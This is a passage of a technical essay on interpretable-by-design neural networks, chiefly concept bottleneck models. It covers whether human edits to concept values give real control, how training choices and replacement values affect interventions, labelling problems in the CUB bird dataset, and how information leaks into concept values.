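# Do Interpretable-by-Design Models Give Control as Well as Transparency?

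## What transparency and control each require

An interpretable-by-design neural network is built so that part of its computation uses variables a person can read. An ordinary image classifier turns a photograph into a label through a long series of matrix operations, and its intermediate values have no names. An interpretable bird classifier might display "red wing, hooked beak" as an intermediate step in identifying the species. People who build such models usually promise transparency, meaning that a user can see what a prediction is based on. They also promise control, meaning that a user who sees that the wing in the photograph is really brown can change that entry and get a better answer.

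The display on its own supports only transparency. A reader who sees "red wing, hooked beak" learns that two variables inside the network took high values, and can compare their labels with the photograph. If the wing is plainly brown, the reader has good reason to distrust the species name. But the display doesn't show what would happen if the reader switched "red wing" off. The name might change to the right species, change to another wrong one, or stay the same.

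People also benefit by different amounts from reading the properties behind a model's prediction and from editing them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies in which 705 people classified emails or sparrows with varying amounts of help. In the sparrow task, people got 73% right unaided, 79% when they saw the model's label, 82% when they also saw the six visual properties behind it, and 83% when they could edit those properties, so most of the gain came without editing. About a third of the people who could edit never did. The rest reached 86%, significantly better than the group that saw only labels, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. In the email task, where properties such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, accuracy was about the same on trials with and without edits.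 *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which reports an earlier set of studies, found that users' edits made the displayed properties more accurate but hardly improved the final predictions. Users' trust still rose, to the point of overtrust in the lay group.

### The parts of a concept bottleneck

A *concept* is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "has a red wing", and that is tied to a variable inside the model. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), an older idea that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adapted to modern deep networks. Its *concept encoder* turns the photograph into concept values, say 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.8 for "hooked beak". Its *label predictor* then predicts the species using only those values. In an *intervention*, a person replaces a predicted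 concept value with one they have chosen and reruns the label predictor. *Intervenability* is how far a model's predictions improve when people correct its wrong concept values.

The encoder g maps an input x to concept values ĉ = g(x) = (ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ), and the label predictor f maps those values to the output ŷ = f(g(x)). To correct concept i, the user replaces ĉᵢ with the true value cᵢ, leaves the other values unchanged and recomputes f.

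*Leakage* is information in a concept's representation, Ĉᵢ, beyond what the concept's true value, Cᵢ, carries. When the extra information concerns the label Y, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses this as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where I is mutual information, or how much information one variable gives about another. A concept set is *incomplete* when the named concepts do not hold all the information the task needs. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the label remains even when every true concept value is known.

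### Built in, or added afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the best-known case for building models that are interpretable from the start. It opposed training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that an approximation can match a model's outputs while using quite different inputs.

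Rudin's argument for interpretable models already included control. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves, without knowing how much it should change the score. Her alternative was a three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes, and it predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS did with its 130-odd inputs. Images are harder, as she acknowledged, because pixels have no inherent meaning, and concept layers are an attempt to supply it.

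Researchers who start from a finished network can train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept in the network's internal activations. They can also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or language models then label the features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the network may ignore it. They add that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features. Madsen and colleagues are promoting their own interpretable-by-design language model, Steerling-8B, but their point about probes does not depend on it. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*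 (2026) likewise argues that researchers have to edit a representation and measure the response to learn whether it can be used to change the model's behaviour.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) turned up features for simple topics such as coffee, snow and chess in four language models. They used probes, sparse autoencoders and "lenses", which translate activations into vocabulary words. The edits often worked, but unevenly across features and models, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. So methods applied after training can give some control, but they don't guarantee it. They may also identify concepts less accurately to begin with. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues' probes on a standard network got 9% of concepts wrong, against 3% for their bottleneck models.

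### Four requirements for control

Building the concepts in does not settle the matter either, as a toy model shows. Suppose species A has red wings and a hooked beak. Write r for the displayed value of "red wing" and h for "hooked beak":

```
(r, h) = g(x)
score for A = r + h
```

Suppose the encoder misses the red wing in a photograph of A, so the screen shows r = 0, h = 1. When the user sets r to 1, the score for A rises from 1 to 2, as it should. We now change only the second line and keep the first, so the display stays as readable as before. Let q(x) be something the network detects in the photograph but does not display.

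Control requires that an edit change the output. If the second line is "score for A = q(x)", editing r and h has no effect on the score. Koh and colleagues trained a similar network as a baseline. It learned to predict the concepts and the bird species side by side, with no path from one to the other. Its error was 16.2%, the lowest of all their bird models, compared with 19.9% for their best bottleneck. Someone choosing by accuracy and a legible display would have chosen this model, even though editing its concepts could not change its species predictions.

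In a strict bottleneck, the label predictor receives only the concepts, so fixing the concepts fixes the output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three premises of interpretability. The other two are that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, and that the concepts combine in ways simple enough for the user to follow. The paper distinguishes architectures that guarantee that the concepts fix the output from training penalties that only encourage it. A model trained with such a penalty may respond as expected on familiar inputs and differently on others.

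**Correctness.** The output has to move in the right direction. Let q(x) be 1 for photographs of A and 0 for other birds, and let the second line be "score for A = h − r + 3q(x)". This model separates A from everything else perfectly, since A always scores at least 2 and other birds at most 1. Yet correctly telling the model that the wing is red lowers the score for A. Correcting concepts can also increase prediction error in real models, which Verghese and colleagues call intervention harm. Koh and colleagues trained one model to prioritize the final label far above the concepts, and it graded knee X-rays slightly worse when given the true concept values.

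"Right" here refers to the prediction, not to the effect of changing something in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, causing swelling in a patient's knee would not give them arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its estimate of how severe the arthritis is.

Low harm from corrections can mean only that a model barely reacts to them, as Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They tested breast-ultrasound models and measured the harmful and helpful effects of each correction separately. Training for the worst case reduced the harm, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit by more. Those models would have seemed improved if only harm had been measured.

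**Specificity** requires an edit to leave unrelated things alone. Suppose species B and C have identical wings, but B has a hooked beak and C a straight one. The model scores B as h + r and C as (1 − h) + 1.5r, where h is its estimate that the beak is hooked and r is its estimate for a feature of the wings. When the beak is clear, the model gets both species right. When the beak is doubtful, say h = 0.6, B leads by 0.6 to 0.4 until the user corrects r from 0 to 1, and then C leads by 1.9 to 1.6. Correcting the wing feature has changed the model's answer, which should have depended on the beak. Edits to language models can do more of this kind of damage because they can change a whole text. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, pushing a model toward a topic often made its writing less coherent.

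**Predictability.** The user should be able to predict the size of an edit's effect. If the score for A is h + r·q(x), with q(x) anywhere between 0.1 and 5 depending on the photograph, every correct edit helps, but the user can't guess by how much. In a linear label predictor that reads plain concept values, by contrast, correcting concept i shifts a species' score by wᵢ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ), where wᵢ is the fixed weight of that concept for that species, so the user can work out the effect before making the edit. Lai and colleagues note that this is not true of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, because the shift then also depends on the image.

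A model can meet almost any combination of these requirements and fail the rest. For example, with the line "score for A = h − r", we can predict exactly what effect an edit will have, but that effect is wrong.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

The difference between a predictable edit and a correct one resembles a distinction that Madsen and colleagues draw. They treat a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description in words that a person reads. An explanation of a prediction assigns each variable a contribution to the output. The explanation can be wrong about how a variable affects the output or about what the variable represents.

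An explanation is *causally faithful* if the variable it describes affects the output as described. The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output, and edits to it must stay within the range that training covered. The explanation must also let a reader predict the effect of an edit in advance, with |Δ − Δ̂| below some tolerance ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the predicted change. *Semantic faithfulness* requires an accurate description of what the variable holds, and the described variables together must account for enough of the prediction to make the explanation worth reading.

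Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also holds information about gender, a problem known as leakage. The explanation may predict the exact effect of turning "sports" down, which makes it causally faithful. But a user who turns it down to remove sport will also change how the model handles gender, with no warning on the screen.

Architecture alone can provide causal faithfulness, but not semantic faithfulness. If a model's output is a plain sum of concept contributions, the forecast for an edit is exact (ξ = 0) by algebra. Whether the words "red wing" correctly describe a variable depends on the labels, the training and what else the variable has come to encode. Response and predictability therefore depend mostly on causal faithfulness, while correctness and specificity also need semantic faithfulness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes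 a similar distinction for *steering*, which means pushing a generative model's output toward or away from a concept by changing its internal values. Successful steering shows that changing those values can move the output, but not that the model represents the concept, since the same change may affect several concepts together.

### The birds behind most of the evidence

Most vision experiments on these questions use CUB, a dataset of 11,788 Flickr images of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Crowd workers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image, in 28 groups such as belly colour, which has 15 options. CUB suits concept research because most attributes are a colour, pattern or shape of one body part, which a person can check by looking. Caltech warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, the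 collection on which many vision networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of its test images.

Researchers seldom use all 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112, and because the crowd's labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. Later work has largely kept this version. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and others use a reduced version, CUB-Incomplete, with 22 concepts in 7 groups, to study what happens when the concept set is incomplete.

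Majority voting gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so a sparrow photographed from behind still counts as having a striped breast. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network can therefore score 100% on the voted concepts by recognising the species and recalling its labels, without using the breast, wing or beak. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original per-image concept labels alone, the best reached 37.5% accuracy on species, while published concept models report more than 70%. The labels are too noisy for 37.5% to be a ceiling, but a good part of the published models' accuracy must come from something other than the annotated concepts.

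They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how the concept's score changed. In a concept embedding model, the score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random patch, though the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. This matters for control because the label predictor learns from the encoder's scores for concepts such as "curved beak". If those scores track the species as a whole, a person who looks at the beak and corrects the score is supplying a value with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test any edits, so their results don't show how much this reduces control. In their sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand, which is feasible for 20 images but hardly for 11,788.

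## What happens when a concept value is overwritten

Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a concept bottleneck model to grade the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray. The model lists a bone spur, but she can tell that it is an image artefact. She overwrites the value for "bone spur" with "absent", and the label predictor produces a new grade from the edited concept values. The encoder does not run again, so the X-ray now affects the result only through the values she left in place.

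This is why a strict bottleneck seems to guarantee a response to an edit. Two X-rays with identical lists must get identical grades, however different they look. Her edit also leaves the other concept values unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) points out that marking a warbler as mainly yellow in a standard CBM does not raise the model's estimate that the crown is yellow.

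### A worked example

Take a model with three concepts, a yes-or-no output and a linear label predictor:

```
logit = −1 + 2c₁ + 1.5c₂ − c₃
probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))
```

The *logit* is a score with no upper or lower limit, and the second line converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the encoder produces the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), the logit is −1 + 0.4 + 1.35 − 0.1 = 0.65, which gives a probability of about 0.66. Suppose a user sees that the first concept is plainly present and changes 0.2 to 1. The logit rises to 2.25 and the probability to about 0.90.

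The logit rose by 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, as it would for any input on which the encoder gave the first concept 0.2. The change in probability also depends on the starting logit. If the second concept had been at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same edit would have raised the probability from 0.37 to 0.74.

A larger probability of "yes" is an improvement only if the right answer is yes. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a measure of intervenability:

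```
intervenability = average of [ L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]
```

Here L is the prediction loss, ĉ is the list before editing, c′ is the list after editing, and the average is over inputs and the edits that users might make. With the usual logarithmic loss, the edit above lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.10 when the right answer is yes. When the right answer is no, the same edit raises the loss from 1.07 to 2.35, even though the user was right about the concept. Some such cases are unavoidable when concepts make an answer likely but not certain, so the average matters more than any single case. A negative average means corrections do more harm than good.

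### Three ways to train the two parts

The weights in the example came from nowhere, but in a real model they come from training, and the way in which the two parts are trained decides what an edit will do. There are two losses to reduce. The concept loss, L_C, compares the encoder's values with the concept labels in the training data. The task loss, L_Y, compares the final prediction with the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

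```
independent:  g minimises L_C(g(x), c)
              f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)
sequential:   g minimises L_C(g(x), c)
              then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed
joint:        f and g together minimise
              L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)
```

In **independent** training, the label predictor f learns from the true concept values c, so it does not learn to allow for the encoder's mistakes. This is a weakness when nobody corrects the concept list, because the encoder's output looks different from f's training data, but it becomes a strength when somebody corrects the whole list and the input matches that data. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats independent training as the extreme case of training a model on fully corrected concepts.

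In **sequential** training, f learns from the encoder's predicted concept values, so it can compensate for their errors. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.6 when a concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. If the concept's presence should raise the logit by 2, f needs a weight of 10, because the two outputs differ by only 0.2. The predictions are then correct when no one edits the concept value, but a user who changes 0.4 to 1 raises the logit by 6, three times as much as the concept warrants.

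The label predictor can also learn to ignore a concept that the encoder gets wrong too often, and editing that concept then has little effect. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can limit the gains from correction, although the researchers 
imposed the change by hand. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, using a known rule about body parts. The rule depended partly on knees, which their encoder detected no better than chance. Setting the weight on knees to zero made the model more accurate without corrections. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, against about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. Choosing between the models on uncorrected accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the one that was less accurate after correction.

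**Joint** training lets the encoder adapt as well. The task loss can shift concept values away from their annotated meaning whenever that helps the final prediction, which is one way leakage can arise. λ sets how strongly the concept labels counteract this shift. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

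If a user corrects three of ten concept values, f receives a mixture of true and predicted values. None of the three methods trains f on such mixtures, although most real edits would produce them.

### Which number to write in

Overwriting a concept with "the wing is red" requires a number, and the right number depends on what the encoder passes to the label predictor. Suppose the encoder's logit for "red wing" is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. A model with *hard* concepts rounds this probability to 1 before passing it on, while a model with *soft* concepts passes on the probability or the logit itself.

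Hard concepts are the easiest to edit, since the user's yes or no is already in the right format. However, rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that hard models start with more errors than soft ones, but that the gap closes quickly as users correct the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025), a hard model trained on the 112 CUB concepts identified 67.4% of birds correctly with no corrections. Its accuracy averaged about 96% over the full run from no corrections to all concepts corrected.

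A user can overwrite a concept's probability with 0 or 1, but no finite logit corresponds to either value. Koh and colleagues had this problem with their sequential and joint bird models, which pass logits to the label predictor. They instead set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training images to mark the concept as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

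This rule keeps the new value within the range used to train the label predictor, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that the model's own logit may already be more extreme than the percentile. If the 95th percentile for "red wing" is 3 and the model gave this bird a 4, a user who confirms the red wing lowers the value to 3. The rule also works poorly for rare concepts. Koh and colleagues kept concepts that apply to as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. Even if the encoder ranks the images perfectly, the 95th percentile for such a concept lies near the border between birds that have it and birds that don't, so a user who is certain that the concept is present enters a value that indicates uncertainty.

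Other researchers choose the value differently. Espinosa Zarlenga sets the logit to +5 or −5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. These values are clear answers but may lie well outside a concept's usual range. Vandenhirtz and colleagues, whose model also uses the edited logit to update related concepts, require the new value to move toward the user's answer without going too far from the model's original estimate. Koh and colleagues suspected that their percentile rule partly explained why edits worked less well on some models. To check, they trained a joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

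Overwriting a concept value with 0 or 1 can affect accuracy even if the user corrects nothing, because it removes the decimals. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by rounding a model's own concept values to 0 or 1 and writing them back. When the concept set came from an automated pipeline, this lowered accuracy about as much as writing in the true values did, so the damage came from losing the decimals, not from the corrections. When the concepts were those in the robots' rule, the true values helped more than the model's own rounded values.

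### The first experiments, on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three training methods in 2020, and their results are still the starting point for work on interventions. An oracle, a program that looks up the recorded concept labels, stood in for the human expert. The table shows the errors before correction and the effect of correcting concepts.

| Training | Knee X-rays: error before corrections | Birds: error before corrections | Effect of corrections |
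|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | Most helpful on both tasks |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | Helpful, but less so |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | Helpful on X-rays, not on birds |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | No concepts to correct |

The knee dataset held 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space in particular parts of the knee. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance between the predicted and correct grades. The researchers corrected the concepts in a fixed order, beginning with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although its error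 was slightly higher than that of the other two models before any corrections.

Two variants did worse. One was the model mentioned earlier that got worse with true concept values, a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of the main joint model's λ = 1. The other had a single linear layer as its label predictor instead of a three-layer network. It was about as accurate before corrections but gained less from them, even with independent training. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps a weighted sum of ten findings is too crude a rule for the grade, and this only shows once the findings are accurate. The result is inconvenient because users can work out in advance how a linear label predictor will respond to a correction.

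Part of the gain on the X-rays also comes from how the dataset was built. For patients who never reached a certain grade of arthritis in either knee, radiologists did not assess most of the concepts, and the researchers filled in zeros. A "true" value of zero could therefore reveal to the label predictor that the patient had never had a high grade, which is close to the answer itself. Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said showing this would take studies with people.

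On the bird photographs, the bottleneck models' 3% error rate on concepts still meant three or four wrong entries per photograph. The oracle corrected concepts in groups, so a single query about wing colour corrected every wing-colour entry. It took the groups in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups, probably because many queries were irrelevant to the bird. The joint model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve with them. The comparison is not quite fair to the joint model, because the independent model was trained on zeros and ones and did not need the percentile rule.

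Body parts that the photograph does not show caused another problem. Koh and colleagues set those concepts to 0, as if the bird lacked the property. Shin and colleagues tested this practice using only images on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting value. For example, a black tern with its wings out of view gets a 0 for "black wing", so the label predictor receives concept values that no longer match a black tern. Some of the harm from interventions in bird experiments may therefore come from setting concepts to the wrong values.

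### How well the results hold up elsewhere

When Shin and colleagues corrected all the concepts on CUB, the error fell to 0%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, with majority voting, a fully corrected list of concepts identifies the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs that experts annotated with clinical concepts, about 29% of predictions were still wrong with every concept corrected. Corrections on this dataset raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever method the researchers used to choose the concepts. They suspected that the dataset provided too few concepts for the task, and that leakage might be involved.

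Later experiments on birds also found that accuracy can fall partway through a series of corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports pronounced dips in the accuracy of joint models with soft concepts when about half of the concept groups had been corrected. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), standard CBMs sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Both papers plausibly attribute this to leakage, but the label predictor's lack of training on half-corrected lists could produce a similar dip. The choice of replacement value may also contribute. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used the percentile rule for soft concepts and likewise reports that a standard CBM got worse on CUB after certain interventions.

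The robot drawings provide a cleaner test because the researchers knew both the rule and the true value of every concept. Using the seven concepts in the rule, the standard CBM of Skirzyński and colleagues was 84.5% accurate without corrections, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised the CBM's accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting all the concepts raised it to 92.0%. So the basic procedure can work very well when the concepts cover the task and their labels are accurate. But drawings with a handful of clearly defined parts are an easy case, and the researchers warn that their figures may overestimate performance on real data.

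### What the bottleneck guarantees

Of the four requirements for control, **response** is the one a strict bottleneck comes closest to guaranteeing, but the guarantee covers only the list of concepts as a whole. Editing an individual concept does nothing if its weight is zero, as it was for knees in the constrained robot model.

**Correctness** depends on what both the encoder and the label predictor have learned. Correcting a single concept can make the answer wrong even when the label predictor's rule is right and nothing leaks. In the worked example, suppose the true concepts are (1, 0, 0), which give "yes" a probability of 0.73, and the encoder produces (0, 1, 0). Its two mistakes nearly cancel, so the model still outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.62. If the user corrects only the second concept, the probability falls to 0.27 and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the first concept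 as well returns the probability to 0.73.

The bottleneck provides only part of **specificity**. Overwriting one concept value leaves the others unchanged, but if the encoder has also stored information about the beak in the value for "red wing", overwriting that value erases the beak information too. Nothing in the architecture prevents the encoder from storing information this way.

How predictable an edit's effect is depends on the label predictor the designer chose. A linear predictor lets a user calculate the effect in advance, as in the worked example. With a three-layer network like the one in the knee experiments, the effect of marking a bone spur as absent can depend on the other nine concepts, and the practical way to find out is to make the edit and see the result.

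## How extra information leaks into concept values

Suppose species A and species B both have red wings. An encoder gives "red wing" a value of 0.95 for every photograph of A and 0.65 for every photograph of B, perhaps because B's wing is a duller red. Both values are above 0.5, so the encoder gets the concept right every time. The label predictor has only this concept to go on, and it has learned the following rule:

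```
logit for A = 20c − 16

A:  20 × 0.95 − 16 = +3
B:  20 × 0.65 − 16 = −3
```

The model predicts A when the logit is positive and B when it is negative, so it classifies every bird correctly. Suppose a user looks at a photograph of B, sees that the wing is certainly red, and sets c to 1. The logit becomes 20 − 16 = +4, and the model predicts A with a probability of 0.98. With this edit, photographs of A are still classified correctly, but every photograph of B is misclassified. The user's edit is accurate, but it removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.65, which was the only information the model used to distinguish the two species.

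If half of the birds are A, a model needs 1 bit of information to name the species. The true concept value is 1 for every bird, so it supplies 0 bits. The predicted value supplies the whole bit. This is *task leakage*, the kind defined earlier. A value can also hold extra information about another concept:

```
leakage between concepts:  I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
```

If A has a hooked beak and B a straight one, the value for "red wing" also carries 1 bit about the beak. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) tends to correlate with its stage (how far it has spread), but doctors assess the two separately. A model's value for grade could mislead them if it also contains information about stage.

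Extra information leaks easily into concept values that are decimals. A value that can only be 0 or 1 carries extra information only when it is wrong, because otherwise it equals the true value.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) cut the bottleneck down to a single concept. They trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts in the knee X-ray data that Koh and colleagues had used. For comparison, an oracle predicted the severity grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracles' errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single learned concept value carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together.

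Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent training avoid the problem, because those models had errors close to the oracles'. But the sequential models matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09, so a little information may have leaked there too. The researchers also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a value. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They warn that saliency methods may not suit concept models, so the X-ray errors are better evidence.

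Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that an encoder can leak information about a task it was never trained on. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and defined two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones, and accuracy on that task should be 50%. With sequential training, a label predictor that took the encoder's probabilities as input reached 69%.

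The encoder's probability for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also contains information about where the image lies relative to other images. This probability had a correlation of −0.72 with the image's position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Randomly defined concepts leaked information in the same way, and using more of them increased the leakage.

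Their second experiment tested what happens when a concept is missing. Three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least two were true, but the model had only the first two. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third. Their true values therefore allow an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875, which is what a network trained on them scored. A joint bottleneck model with the same two concepts scored 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

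Mahinpei and colleagues also tried forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Information still leaked between them, since two uncorrelated quantities can still carry a good deal of information about each other.

### Why training produces leakage

Joint training can reward a leak directly. An encoder that outputs 0.95 for both species leaves the task loss at 0.69 on average, the loss of a coin toss. The encoder in the opening example lowers B's value to 0.65, which raises the average concept loss by 0.19 but cuts the average task loss to 0.05. With the joint loss L_Y + λ · L_C, the leak reduces the joint loss for any λ below about 3.4.

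A larger λ does not rule out leakage, because a steeper label predictor can work with a smaller gap. If the encoder outputs 0.95 for A and 0.94 for B, the rule "600c − 567" again gives logits of +3 and −3. The concept loss rises by only 0.005, so the leak still lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 120. The leak is also more dangerous, since setting c to 1 now moves B's logit from −3 to +33. Real training seldom produces weights that large, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage falls as λ rises and then levels off above zero. At λ above about 10, the models began to fail at the task or to leak more again.

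Missing concepts can also increase leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three synthetic tasks, the accuracy attainable with true concepts fell from 100% to between 66% and 79%. Leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons, and the highest λ they tried did not fully prevent it.

A label predictor that is too simple for the task has a similar effect. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can express this rule, but the encoder can bend its values until a sum works:

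| Concepts present | Predicted values | Sum | Answer if "yes" means above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Exactly one | 0.95, 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Every concept value is on the correct side of 0.5, and every answer is right. But if the true values replace these, the sums are 0, 1 and 2, and the model is wrong whenever either concept is present.

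Parisini and colleagues tested this by adding non-linear terms to their three tasks while keeping linear label predictors, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. On pictures of coloured shapes, a linear predictor reached 86% accuracy from the true concepts, a model with hard concepts reached 85%, and a soft model reached 99.8%. The altered tabular task is weaker evidence because, as the paper prints it, a linear predictor with weights of 1, 1 and 2 can solve it perfectly. Leakage on non-linear tasks is a problem for designers who choose a linear label predictor to make edits predictable, because the concept values lose their meaning even though the predictor's rule stays readable.

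More flexible parts bring a different risk, because they can store and decode finer differences. Models that pass on logits, which have no upper or lower limit, leaked more at their best setting than models that pass on probabilities. Concept embedding models have still more room, because they represent each concept as a vector. Parisini and colleagues trained such models with 16-number vectors for concepts that are either present or absent. At every setting the researchers tried, the vectors grouped by task label as well as by whether the concept was present. Faithful vectors would have formed only two clusters per concept. Training the concepts more strictly made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others.

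### What the measures can detect

The simplest measure of leakage compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. Any surplus must come from information beyond those concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* applies this measure to small pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. A standard CBM scored 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points, but its accuracy fell to about 60% as the researchers corrected its concept values.

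Parisini and colleagues measure the information itself, with one score for each kind of leakage:

```
CTLᵢ  = max( 0, [ I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) ] / H(Y) )

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)·H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)·H(Cⱼ)) )
```

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, as a share of the label's total information. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the equivalent measure for pairs of concepts. The researchers average CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs.

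Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together and ask how much the predicted values add for someone who already knows every true value:

```
I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)
```

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together.

These measures give different results in cases simple enough to work out by hand. In the first row below, A and B share the only concept, as in the opening example. In the second, the model also has an accurate beak concept that separates A from B, but the label predictor still relies on the decimals of "red wing".

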